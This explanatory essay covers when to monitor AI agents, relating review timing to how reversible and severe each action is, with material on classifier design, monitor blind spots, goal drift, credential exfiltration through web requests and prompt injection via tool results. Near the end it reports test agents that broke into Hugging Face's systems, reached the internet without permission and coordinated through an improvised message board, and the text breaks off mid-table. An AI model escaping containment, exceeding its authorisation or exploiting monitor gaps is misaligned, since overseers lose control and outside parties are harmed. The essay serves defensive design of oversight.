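# Matching the Timing of AI Monitoring to How Reversible and Severe Each Action Is

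## Agents, monitors and the time before an action does harm

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out through other programs. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process invoices and run servers, and often leave them to work unwatched for long stretches. Because an agent's mistakes affect real systems, many of these companies also run monitors. A monitor is a person, a program or another AI model that examines an agent's actions or reasoning and can raise an alert or stop the agent.

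A monitor's timing matters as much as its accuracy in telling harmful actions from harmless ones. A warning about a mistaken payment can save the full sum if it comes before the money leaves, and perhaps part of it if the bank can still recall the transfer. After that, the warning mostly helps to prevent the next mistake.

### Agents and tool calls

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. For example, an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip transcribes each photo, sorts the expense into a category and submits it. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

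The model at the centre of this loop only produces text. To act, it issues a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A call to the payment tool, for example, might include a payee, an account number and an amount. The software around the model receives the request, runs it and returns the result as text. A check can prevent an action only if it happens between the request and its execution, and that gap is usually very short.

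Many tool calls change nothing outside the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Judging by download counts, action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. From here on, "action" means a step that modifies something outside the agent, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment.

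A company that sells kitchen equipment online might give one agent six kinds of work. The agent edits files in its own workspace, deletes records from the production database (the live one the shop depends on), pays suppliers' invoices, emails customers, pushes code to public repositories and grants staff access rights to internal systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists invoice payments, refunds, emails and code commits among the routine work of agents that companies already deploy. Agents also make mistakes with access rights in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude responded to a request for read-only access to billing by choosing a role with full administrative control.

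### What a monitor can see

A monitor may receive the proposed action, the whole transcript, or the model's written reasoning. The transcript is the record of the user's requests, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The proposed action alone gives little evidence, because a payment of €4,300 to a supplier looks the same whether or not anybody asked for it. Most monitors therefore also get some of the transcript.

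Anthropic and OpenAI give their monitors different parts of the transcript. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, itself an AI model, that judges the actions of the coding agent Claude Code before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and they remove tool results because hostile instructions tend to enter there, hidden in a web page or a file. Without this context, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked that name up or made it up. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which does a similar job for the coding agent Codex, receives tool outputs and the agent's visible updates. That should help it trace where a name came from, but it also exposes the reviewer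 more to whatever an attacker has planted.

Neither reviewer reads the model's reasoning, the chain of thought that many current models write out before they answer or act. Yet according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If the model writes down a harmful plan, a monitor that reads the reasoning may also see it several steps before the model issues the call that does the damage. Anthropic treats the two kinds of check as complementary, since checking actions can catch a rule violation even when the model conceals its intentions, and reading the reasoning can reveal harmful intentions behind actions that look harmless.

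### Placement and latency

Placement is where the monitor sits in the sequence. It can examine the agent's reasoning, intercept a requested action before it runs, check each action just after it has run, or review the whole session at the end. Latency is how long the monitor takes to reach a verdict and have it enforced.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts execution or escalates to a person. The phrase "real-time monitoring" covers both responses, but their delays can differ by hours. If the software halts the agent, the delay is just the computer's processing time. If it messages an engineer, the delay also includes the time the engineer takes to respond, and the agent may keep working in the meantime.

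Claude Code's auto mode shows that the two choices can be made separately within one product. For ordinary actions, the check always runs just before execution, and the engineers worked on reducing its latency and cost. The classifier's first stage gives only a yes or no, and the actions it flags go to a second stage that reasons at length. When the main agent hands part of a job to a subagent, the classifier checks at the start, when it can refuse the handover, and again when the subagent returns its results. In the second check it reads the full history of what the subagent did, but those actions have already run, and a bad verdict only attaches a warning to the results.

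A fast monitor can catch a harmful action too late when a slower one would catch it in time. A program that takes two seconds to check an invoice, but runs only after the payment tool, will report a fraudulent invoice after the company has paid it. A clerk who takes an hour can still stop the payment if it requires the clerk's signature.

### The same email under three timings

Companies mostly use three arrangements. Under blocking review, an action runs only after a review approves it. Under delayed execution, the system accepts the action but holds it for a set time, during which someone can cancel it. After-the-fact review, which *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls post-hoc auditing, uses records to examine actions that have already run.

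Suppose that at 14:00 the kitchen company's agent is about to email a price list to 3,000 customers but has attached the wrong file, a spreadsheet with every customer's address and order history. A reviewer needs six minutes to open the attachment and see the mistake.

| | Blocking review | Delayed execution, ten-minute hold | After-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The email waits; the reviewer starts | The system schedules the email for 14:10; the reviewer starts | The email goes out; the reviewer starts |
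| 14:06 | The reviewer refuses it; no customer receives the file | The reviewer cancels it; no customer receives the file | The reviewer raises an alert; 3,000 inboxes hold the file |
| If the reviewer is away until 15:00 | The email is still waiting | The email went out at 14:10 | The file has been out for an hour before anyone looks |
| If the attachment had been the right one | Customers get it six minutes late | Customers get it ten minutes late | Customers get it at once |

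The third row shows how blocking review differs from delayed execution. If nobody responds, the action goes ahead under delayed execution but remains blocked under blocking review. The table also favors after-the-fact review by assuming that the reviewer starts immediately. A company that reads its logs each midnight would learn of this email ten hours after sending it.

The reviewer is right in all three columns and would score the same on a test of accuracy each time, but the columns differ in whether the verdict comes in time to stop the email. In the third column, the detection delay (the time from a harmful action to the alert that identifies it) is six minutes. That is quick for most purposes, and the company can use the alert to warn its customers, but it cannot get the spreadsheet back. If the agent had spoiled a file in its workspace instead, an alert the next morning would probably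 have been soon enough, because version control keeps the earlier copy. Anthropic relies on this in auto mode, which allows edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier.

### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe a monitor's accuracy. Recall is the share of harmful actions it catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it alerts on or blocks.

Anthropic published the miss rate and false alarm rate for the version of auto mode that ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model. The full two-stage classifier missed 17% of a set of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the monitor would catch 83 of them and block about 40 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly two in three alerts would be correct. The fast first stage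 on its own would catch 93 of the 100, but its 8.5% false alarm rate means it would also block about 840 harmless actions, and about nine in ten alerts would be wrong.

The share of alerts that are false depends as much on the mix of actions as on the monitor. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful, the full classifier catches about eight and still raises its 40 false alarms, so most alerts are now false. (The 17% miss rate is a rough figure because it comes from 52 actions, of which about nine were missed.) Developers sometimes deliberately accept lower recall to reduce false alarms. OpenAI did so with an automatic code reviewer, reasoning that people will bypass a check that is slow or noisy.

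Neither number has a clock in it. A monitor that identifies every fraudulent invoice three weeks after payment has a recall of 100%.

### Goal drift

A reviewer could see what was wrong with the email by looking at that one action. Goal drift, a gradual change in what an agent pursues, can be seen more easily across many actions than in any single one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, give the example of a coding agent told to modify particular files, which keeps to them at first but gradually moves into forbidden directories.

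An agent may widen its work for good reasons. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes this from drift by whether the governing objective changes. An agent that sets out to fix a login bug and also updates a related security library is refining its task, but it has drifted if it moves on to speeding up unrelated database queries. At the kitchen company, an agent told to merge duplicate customer records might go on to delete incomplete records, then those of customers who have not ordered for years, with each deletion looking much like the one before.

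Checks on single actions do poorly here. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested nine signals computed from individual steps on agent runs that used only legitimate tools, including some runs that had left the authorised task. The best signal had an AUC of 73.49%. AUC is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guessing. When a model instead scored complete runs for whether the agent had kept to its role, goal and evidence, the AUC rose above 97%.

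That second figure came from runs that had already finished, so the gain in accuracy required waiting. A company that waits to see the whole run may see the drift clearly only after its records are gone. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, make this objection to checking only at the end. They instead use a second agent that makes a quick judgement at each update and reasons at length only when an intervention seems likely to change the outcome. It raised scores on seven question-answering benchmarks by 6.66 points while intervening less than once per task. The monitor built by He and colleagues also has a version that updates after every step, which detected drift well with the two larger of the models they tried. Checking during a run can therefore recover some of the lost time, though Shen and colleagues worked with search tasks,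 where a late correction wastes effort but destroys nothing.

It is less clear how often agents drift without provocation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models from 2025 in charge of a simulated share portfolio and sent them messages arguing for a different objective. The newer models kept to their goal for all 30 steps, but several drifted when they took over midway from an older model that had already strayed. This is a concern wherever agents continue each other's work. In coding tasks, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that violations tended to increase over time, so good behaviour in an agent's first few actions is weak evidence that it will behave well later.

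### Why one timing will not do for everything

The simplest safe policy would be to review every action before it runs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of the burden with an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area where commands cannot touch anything outside. Manual approval would have interrupted a person for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer that replaced manual approval refused seven. People who face that many requests stop reading them closely, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts they get. An automatic reviewer avoids this fatigue, but it takes time to check each action and misses some of the harmful ones.

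Reviewing everything afterwards removes the waiting and gives the reviewer the whole transcript, and it may be good enough for most of what agents do. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. The kitchen company can review yesterday's workspace edits this morning and lose very little. But if an agent also pushed a password to a public repository yesterday, a stranger may have used it overnight.

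## What makes an action reversible, and how severity differs from it

A company can wait until morning to review the previous day's actions only if someone can still undo them then. Classical AI planning, which searches for sequences of steps that lead to a goal, treats reversibility as a yes-or-no property. *POLAR* (2026) recounts that planners call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. This definition is enough for a program that controls everything in its environment, but a business also has to ask who would carry out the restoring steps, what they would cost, how long they stay possible and what effects would remain afterward.

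Suppose the kitchen company's agent pays a €4,300 invoice to the wrong supplier. The agent cannot take the money back, but the finance manager can ask the bank to recall the transfer, perhaps until that evening. After that, the manager can ask the supplier to return the money, which may take weeks. If the supplier has gone bankrupt by then, the money is probably lost. An action's reversibility is how fully someone can undo its effects, how much expense and effort that takes, and how long it remains possible. The undo window is the time after the action during which someone can still undo its effects with acceptable expense and effort.

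### Conditions for a full undo

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: that state was recorded in full, whoever undoes the action already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A pricing mistake shows how some of the conditions can hold while others fail. Suppose an agent lists a €390 mixer at €39. The shop software keeps a record of old prices and lets the agent change the current one, so for the first few minutes the agent can fully undo the mistake. Once a customer orders a mixer, the agent can still correct the price, but the company has to honour the order or cancel it with an apology. The same action has become less reversible because of what someone else did afterwards.

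Because undoing an action requires authority, whether it is reversible depends on who is trying to undo it. A database administrator may be able to restore a deleted table in ten minutes, but the agent or a night-shift clerk cannot restore it at all. For monitoring, the relevant person is whoever receives the alert. If the clerk receives it, some of the time available to undo the deletion passes before the administrator wakes up.

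An action's name tells a reader little about whether the action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain input box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor came back in none of the three. A rule that always classed closing a tab as reversible, or always as irreversible, would therefore be wrong in some cases.

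### Exact undo, compensation and damage limitation

An exact undo restores the previous state. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) write this condition in *Revisable by Design* as exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id, which means that running action a and then its inverse a⁻¹ has the same effect as doing nothing. Their example is creating a file and then deleting it.

Compensation is a second action that makes up for the first without restoring the earlier state, such as a refund or a correction. The idea comes from database research. A database normally runs a transaction completely or not at all, and it usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends. If the transaction takes hours, everyone else who needs those records has to wait. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into a series of smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, called a saga. Each transaction releases its records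 when it finishes. The programmer supplies a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step that may need one. The system guarantees that it will either run every step, or run the steps up to some Tⱼ and then compensate for them in reverse order, from Cⱼ back to C₁.

If the kitchen company's agent handles a bulk order as a saga, it reserves the stock, charges the customer's card and tries to book a courier. If no courier is available, the system refunds the card and then releases the stock.

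A compensating step cannot just write back the old values, because other people have been using the database in the meantime. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a flight has 80 bookings, the saga adds one, and two other customers then book, bringing the count to 83. Writing back 80 would erase the two later customers' bookings, so the compensating transaction subtracts one and leaves 82. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* makes the more general point that compensation leaves later work that depended on the cancelled transaction in place, and the result may differ from what would have existed had the transaction never run. Some of the difference is harmless. The website Enterprise Integration Patterns gives the example of a reversed bank transfer, which leaves two transfers in the records where there would have been none.

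Compensation always involves some loss, and Zhai and colleagues point out that a smarter agent cannot avoid that loss once it has acted. Only different tools can reduce it, such as a booking service that lets customers cancel. Compensation can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that if the compensating program has a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor cancel it, and a programmer may have to step in. They also accept that some actions, such as firing a missile, have no compensation.

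Damage limitation covers cases where nobody can restore the earlier state or make up for the loss, but somebody can stop it from growing. If an agent publishes a password, the company can replace it to block further access, but a stranger keeps anything they copied before the replacement.

Researchers disagree about where compensation ends and damage limitation begins, as their treatment of messages shows. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise counts a cancellation message after a mistaken notification as compensation. Waghmare and Sufi, however, class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. How much a correction helps depends largely on what the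 message contained. It almost completely repairs an email that gave the wrong opening hours, but does nothing for customers whose addresses were sent out in a spreadsheet.

### How agent systems create reversibility

Software can make an action reversible by preparing to undo it before it runs. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for agents, based on the view that people judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it. The system lets the agent act first and gives the user an undo button.

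GoEX offers two kinds of undo for databases. With versioning, the system holds the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees a clean undo but reduces performance, because other users may have to wait. Alternatively, a language model writes a reverse operation, such as a deletion to cancel an insertion. Other users can carry on, but the model may get the reverse operation wrong. GoEX therefore tries the action and its reverse on a small mock database in an isolated container and reports the result to the user. For files, it offers a similar test or relies on the version-control program Git.

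Many business applications protect records with soft deletion, much as version control protects files. When a user deletes a record, the software marks it as deleted and hides it, but doesn't erase it until later. Until then, removing the mark restores the record. Patil and colleagues suggest a similar method for email, where the system saves a local copy of a message before the agent deletes it.

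Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes a system that automatically takes a snapshot before every destructive step. Parallax separates the model that proposes actions from the program that executes them. Before that program overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component named Chronicle copies the affected contents and links the copy to the action that triggered it. The agent cannot alter these copies. If a user later finds that the action was harmful, one command restores the earlier state. Fokou's experiments measured how well Parallax blocks attacks, how often it blocks legitimate actions and how long its checks take, but not how often a rollback works.

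Fokou claims that no action within the system's own domain is truly irreversible, and explicitly limits the claim to that domain. Chronicle cannot recall an email, a published message or a request to another company's service. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, explains that the agent does not own those effects. A snapshot restores only data that the company holds, which excludes the recipient's inbox. For outside effects, GoEX falls back on "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can do, for example by letting it read email but not send any.

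A developer can always return an agent's memory of a conversation to an earlier point, because that memory is data, but doing so can make matters worse. If the agent paid a supplier after that point, its restored memory doesn't include the payment, and it may pay again. The survey lists such duplicated actions among the failures of long-running agents. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism.

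Waghmare and Sufi's registry of agent tools suggests that many of the changes agents can make cannot be undone. It covers 536 tools from 20 tool servers, 333 of which change nothing. The draft labels classify 115 of the other 203 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. These figures count available tools rather than how often agents use them, so they do not conflict with Anthropic's finding that under 1% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible.

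### Severity is a separate question

Severity is how much harm a wrong action causes if nobody does anything about it. Reversibility is how much of that harm a later repair can remove. Partnership on AI treats severity, reversibility and the capabilities an agent's design gives it as separate factors in deciding how much failure detection the agent needs. Its examples of high stakes include accessing personal and financial data and changing critical code, while it counts scheduling and summarising as low stakes.

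All four combinations occur in the kitchen company's work.

| | Someone can undo it or make it good | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | The agent garbles a product description in its workspace; version control has the earlier text | The agent emails one customer and misspells her name |
| **Severe harm** | The agent deletes every open order from the production database; the company has a complete backup that it has tested | The agent emails 3,000 customers a spreadsheet of everyone's addresses and order history |

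Deleting the orders is severe because it would stop the business if nobody restored them. With the backup, most of the loss comes from the hours before somebody notices and restores the data, so a quick alert is very useful even after the deletion. The misspelt name is permanent, but hardly worth a reviewer's time at any stage. Many of the customer emails that Anthropic counts as irreversible are probably also permanent but minor, so a rule that sends every irreversible action to a person would take up much of that person's attention with trivia.

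Broad categories don't capture these differences. Partnership on AI lists deleting data and sending communications as irreversible, a sensible default when nothing else is known. But the table includes a recoverable deletion and two emails that differ enormously in severity.

Anthropic uses a single scale from 0 to 10 that combines reversibility and severity. It had a model score Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, to compare the harm under automatic and manual approval. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 covers actions such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

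The scale runs diagonally across the table, from small and reversible to large and irreversible, so the other two cells have no obvious score. The email with the misspelt name cannot score 0, because nobody can unsend it, but it does far less harm than anything near 7. The anchor at 7 also does not mention backups, so two deletions could both score 7 even if the company can restore one within the hour and has lost the other for good. A single number is convenient for comparing finished sessions, but it is a poor guide to when a review should happen, because an alert after the fact helps only with the deletion that has a backup.

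### Hard cases

Suppose the agent deletes customer records and the company has a backup that nobody has ever restored. The deletion may be reversible, but the company does not know that, and an emergency is a bad time to find out. Undo procedures can fail in ways their designers did not expect. Waghmare and Sufi tested a documented method for undoing a Git commit (a saved set of changes). It worked in ordinary cases, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the method lost the markers recording the pending merge. They conclude that having an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone. Until the company has rehearsed a restoration, it should probably plan as if the deletion were permanent.

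Restoring even a good backup can erase work done since it was made. In another of their experiments, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the file from a snapshot taken before the agent's edit. In all four variants, this removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. A method that compared the three versions and removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's paragraph. When both had edited the same line, the method stopped and left the file unchanged. Similarly, if the kitchen company restored last night's database at noon, it would lose the morning's orders.

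A secret can be permanently exposed even if it was public for only a minute. If an agent pushes a password to a public repository and deletes it 60 seconds later, the repository looks as it did before, but automated programs may have copied the password in that time. The company has no reliable way to prove that none did, so nobody can show that Waghmare and Sufi's condition about outsiders holds. The company should replace the password and check whether anyone has used it. A new password makes the old one useless, but there is no similar fix for leaked order histories because customers cannot change them.

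An administrator can revoke a mistaken grant of access with one click, and if nobody has used it, the undo is complete. But someone who holds full administrative control for an hour can copy the customer database or create a second account, and revoking the original grant reverses neither, so an access right is only as reversible as the least reversible thing anyone has done with it. This helps explain why Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in their "hard to recover" class, next to the irreversible one, although the change is usually a single setting. The undo window for a grant may close at its first misuse, which could come ten seconds or a month later.

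Some actions are irreversible only in combination. Suppose the kitchen company's agent, told to save storage, deletes the only backup of the customer records. This is reversible because the company can make a new backup from the live database. Later the agent deletes the live records as duplicates, which would also have been reversible if the company still had a backup. A reviewer who judged each deletion by its usual consequences could approve both, and the company would permanently lose the records.

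Leaks often work in a similar way. Fokou describes an agent that reads a file of credentials, writes them into a web address and requests that address. Reading a file changes nothing, and requesting a web page looks like reading, but the request delivers the credentials to whoever runs the site. Parallax attaches a sensitivity label to the data when the agent reads it, and the label stays with the data through to the outgoing request. Waghmare and Sufi use a blunter rule. Once an agent has read any data in a session, their software treats every later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

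The researchers replayed this rule on recorded runs of an agent, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have paused that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that asks for approval only when an action writes something would have paused it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the first rule would have asked for approval only slightly more often, 1,904 times against 1,895. However, it caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treated visits to web pages as possible leaks. When the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reads, it would have paused the harmful action in only 18 attacks.

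Undo windows can also close without anyone noticing. Some expire after a set time, as when an email service stops offering to unsend a message or an application purges its soft-deleted records. Others close when a storage limit is reached. By default, Parallax keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, so if an agent overwrote 150 files in one afternoon, the snapshots of the first 50 would be gone within hours.

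Other people's work can also close the window for undoing an action. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's Git tests, a colleague added a commit after the agent's. The usual command for undoing the latest commit then removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this. *Task-State Governance* addresses the problem with a preview before a rollback, which shows the steps the system can restore and marks those it cannot, so that the user does not assume everything will come back. The preview helps users who have already decided to undo something, but it gives no warning that a window is about to close.

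### Whether anything is strictly reversible

If "reversible" means that undoing an action leaves nothing behind, then arguably no action is reversible. The restored shop has still lost an hour's sales, and customers who saw the error may trust it less. Traces can remain even inside a computer. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in a small database and then deleted it, and in one variant the database kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. A definition this strict puts every action in the same class, so it can't help anyone choose between monitors.

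Zhai and colleagues do not count the time and computation an agent has already used, because these are lost whichever earlier point the agent returns to. That is sound for deciding how far to roll back, but not for deciding when to review, since a later review means more lost time. A company choosing a monitor should count that time as part of the harm.

A better reply is that the company can make this choice by comparing degrees of reversibility, so no action has to be perfectly reversible. It can compare the harm that would remain if an alert came after one minute with the harm that would remain if it came the next morning. For a spoiled workspace file, the difference is small. For the underpriced mixer, it grows with every order. For the customer spreadsheet, almost all the harm is done within the first minute. Trust is harder to assess this way because small losses add up. One apology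 does almost no damage to a customer's trust, but a customer who receives a fifth may leave, so the company has to judge repeated mistakes as a series.

People will also disagree about how reversible an action is, and some of these disagreements affect whether it needs approval. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval of any action it classes as compensable or worse. The choice between "hard to recover" and "irreversible" therefore doesn't affect whether an action waits, but the choice between exactly restorable and compensable does. Their labels look weakest on that second distinction. Sufi reviewed a sample of the registry with an AI system's help, rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft label on 75. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft called exactly restorable, but Sufi gave that label to only two tools.

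## How long each kind of harm can go undetected

To choose a monitor for an action, the kitchen company needs to know how fast the harm from a mistake would grow. Let H(d) be the harm that remains after the best available repair if an effective stop comes d minutes after the action. A stop is effective once the harm can no longer grow, for example because the agent has halted, an access right has stopped working or the bank has agreed to return a payment. An unread alert is not an effective stop.

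H(0) is the harm that remains even if the agent is stopped at the moment of the action. Someone still has to investigate, clean up and restart the agent's job, and a faster monitor cannot reduce that work. The tolerable delay is the longest delay d that keeps the extra harm, H(d) − H(0), within the loss L that the company has decided to accept.

Because the company chooses L, two companies can tolerate different delays for the same mistake. A supermarket chain would barely notice a loss of €4,300, but for a shop with six employees it could be a month's profit.

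### Five shapes of harm

A graph of H(d) usually has one of five shapes, or some mixture of them. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Shape | Example | Harm after 1 minute | After 1 hour | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | The agent garbles a draft file in its workspace | A minute's work to restore the file | The same | The same |
| Immediate | The agent publishes the secret prices that suppliers charge the company | Competitors may already have a copy | The same | The same |
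| Step at a deadline | The agent pays €4,300 to the wrong supplier, and the bank will recall the payment for 60 minutes | None, if the company recalls it | €4,300 | €4,300 |
| Steady growth | The agent corrupts 40 customer records an hour, and each takes €5 of staff time to correct | About €3 | €200 | €4,800 |
| Compounding growth | An intruder uses one account to get into others, and the harm doubles every 10 minutes | Slightly more than at the start | 64 times the harm at the start | Everything the intruder can reach |

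The tolerable delay for the draft file lasts as long as version control keeps the earlier copy and nobody uses the garbled one. The tolerable delay for the secret prices is a few seconds, which is too short for any review that begins after publication. Both graphs are level after the first minute, so someone who started measuring then could mistake one for the other. An alert after an hour is no worse than an alert after five minutes in either case, because little was at stake with the draft and the harm from publishing the prices has already happened.

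When a password leaks, the exposure is immediate, but it may be hours before anyone misuses it, so a quick alert still helps.

When a recall has a deadline, an alert at minute 5 is worth no more than one at minute 40, provided the company can still finish the recall. Some deadlines depend on the time of day. If the courier collects parcels at 17:00, the company has eight hours to correct a wrong address entered at 09:00 but only ten minutes to correct one entered at 16:50, so a single tolerable delay for all address changes would not suit both cases.

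Harm that grows steadily is the easiest to plan for. If the company accepts €400 of extra loss from corrupted records, it can tolerate a delay of two hours, and halving the response time halves the loss. But the growth may not stay steady. Once the last clean backup expires, the company can no longer restore the old records, and the harm increases sharply.

When harm compounds, there is much less time to detect it. Harm that doubles every 10 minutes reaches 64 times its starting level in an hour, and half of that total comes in the last ten minutes. Accepting a larger loss adds little time. If H(d) = H(0) × 2^(d/10), a company that accepts extra harm of ten times H(0) has about 35 minutes, and one that accepts twenty times H(0) has about 44. Doubling the accepted loss adds only nine minutes, compared with two hours for the corrupted records.

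No real harm doubles forever. An intruder, for example, eventually runs out of accounts to take over. The growth may also start late, such as when the company grants access by mistake and weeks pass before anyone misuses it. Because the company can't predict when misuse will begin, it should measure the detection delay from when it granted the access.

### From the action to the repair

Responding to a harmful action usually takes five stages. First, the monitor runs and flags the action. In triage, a person or program works out whether the flag is real and how urgent it is. Someone with the authority then decides what to do, the stop takes effect, and the repair follows. The first four stages together must fit within the tolerable delay. If the repair has its own deadline, as a payment recall does, it must fit within that delay too.

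A company that reports only its detection delay leaves out the time spent after the alert. Suppose an agent pays the wrong supplier at 14:00 and the bank will recall the payment only until 15:00. The monitor runs, a clerk confirms that the flag is real, and the alert reaches the finance manager at 14:30. She compares the invoice with the order, phones the supplier and decides at 15:00 to recall the money. Detection and review each took a reasonable half hour, but together they used up the full hour available for the recall.

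Working backwards from the deadline is safer. If the bank needs 10 minutes to process a recall, the manager must decide by 14:50. If she needs 30 minutes to decide, the alert must reach her by 14:20, which leaves a total of 20 minutes for the monitor and the clerk.

If a recall is easy to withdraw, the company could also have the clerk request one as soon as the alert arrives and let the manager decide afterwards whether to keep it. The manager's half hour would then no longer count towards the deadline.

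### Why slow cases matter more than the average

Suppose the monitor checks payments every 30 minutes and raises an alert at once if it finds a bad one. The manager still takes 30 minutes and the bank 10. A payment waits 15 minutes on average for the next check, so the average response takes 55 minutes, which is inside the window. But the one payment in three that waits more than 20 minutes for its check misses the deadline.

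Slow responses do even more damage when harm compounds. Suppose harm doubles every 10 minutes, and a team stops an intruder in 10 minutes nine times out of ten but takes 100 minutes the tenth time because the alert comes at night. The average harm is about 104 times the starting level, because the one slow response multiplies it by 1,024. An estimate based on the team's average delay of 19 minutes would put the harm at a little under 4 times the starting level.

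Slow responses also tend to cluster. An agent that goes badly wrong can set off dozens of alerts at once, and the staff who sort them fall behind when speed matters most. A company should therefore measure what share of its responses finish within the tolerable delay, including those at weekends and during a flood of alerts, because the average response time can look good even when some responses come too late.

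### Deadlines in factories and cars

Engineers in other industries have long designed safety systems around deadlines of this kind. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in chemical plants and similar facilities, uses the term "process safety time" for the period between a failure and the hazardous event it would cause if the safety system did nothing. If a reactor's cooling pump fails and the vessel would burst twelve minutes later, the process safety time is twelve minutes. Within that time, a sensor has to register the rising temperature, a controller has to respond and a valve has to finish moving. Engineers often allow only half the time for these steps, to leave a margin for sticky valves and bad estimates.

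ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a similar quantity called the fault-tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. For a fault in electric steering, it may be a fraction of a second. The 2018 edition splits the car's response into the time to detect the fault and the time to react to it, which together must be shorter than the interval.

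Both standards measure time from the failure rather than the alarm, so a slow sensor uses up time just as a slow valve does. They mostly deal with a single hazardous event, which corresponds to a step in H(d) at a deadline. H(d) can also describe harm that builds up gradually.

The comparison with agents is imperfect. An engineer can calculate how fast a vessel will heat, whereas an agent might look for a way around the controls meant to stop it. A plant also usually has a safe state to return to, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can do harm, because some of the records may be left in each place.

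Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, proposes a similar test for AI agents. It compares the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time the company needs to raise an alert and stop the agent, under a realistic workload with several runs at once. If the harm can happen first, a monitor that reports afterwards cannot prevent it, and Raftari concludes that software must pause consequential actions before they take effect.

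The shortest observed time is the right one to compare, but a more capable agent may be faster. Elsewhere, Raftari estimates risk by multiplying the probability of a breach by its impact and by the time until containment. This formula assumes that all harm grows steadily. That assumption fits the corrupted records, but when harm compounds, the formula badly understates the harm from a long delay. Raftari also proposes judging response procedures partly by the median time from detection to containment, but the median would not change if the slowest tenth of responses took ten times as long.

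### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access, and it had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report gives times to the minute for many of the events, so readers can work out how long parts of the incident took.

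| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents on the internet without permission | The matter does not reach the leaders who later handle the July 5 incident |
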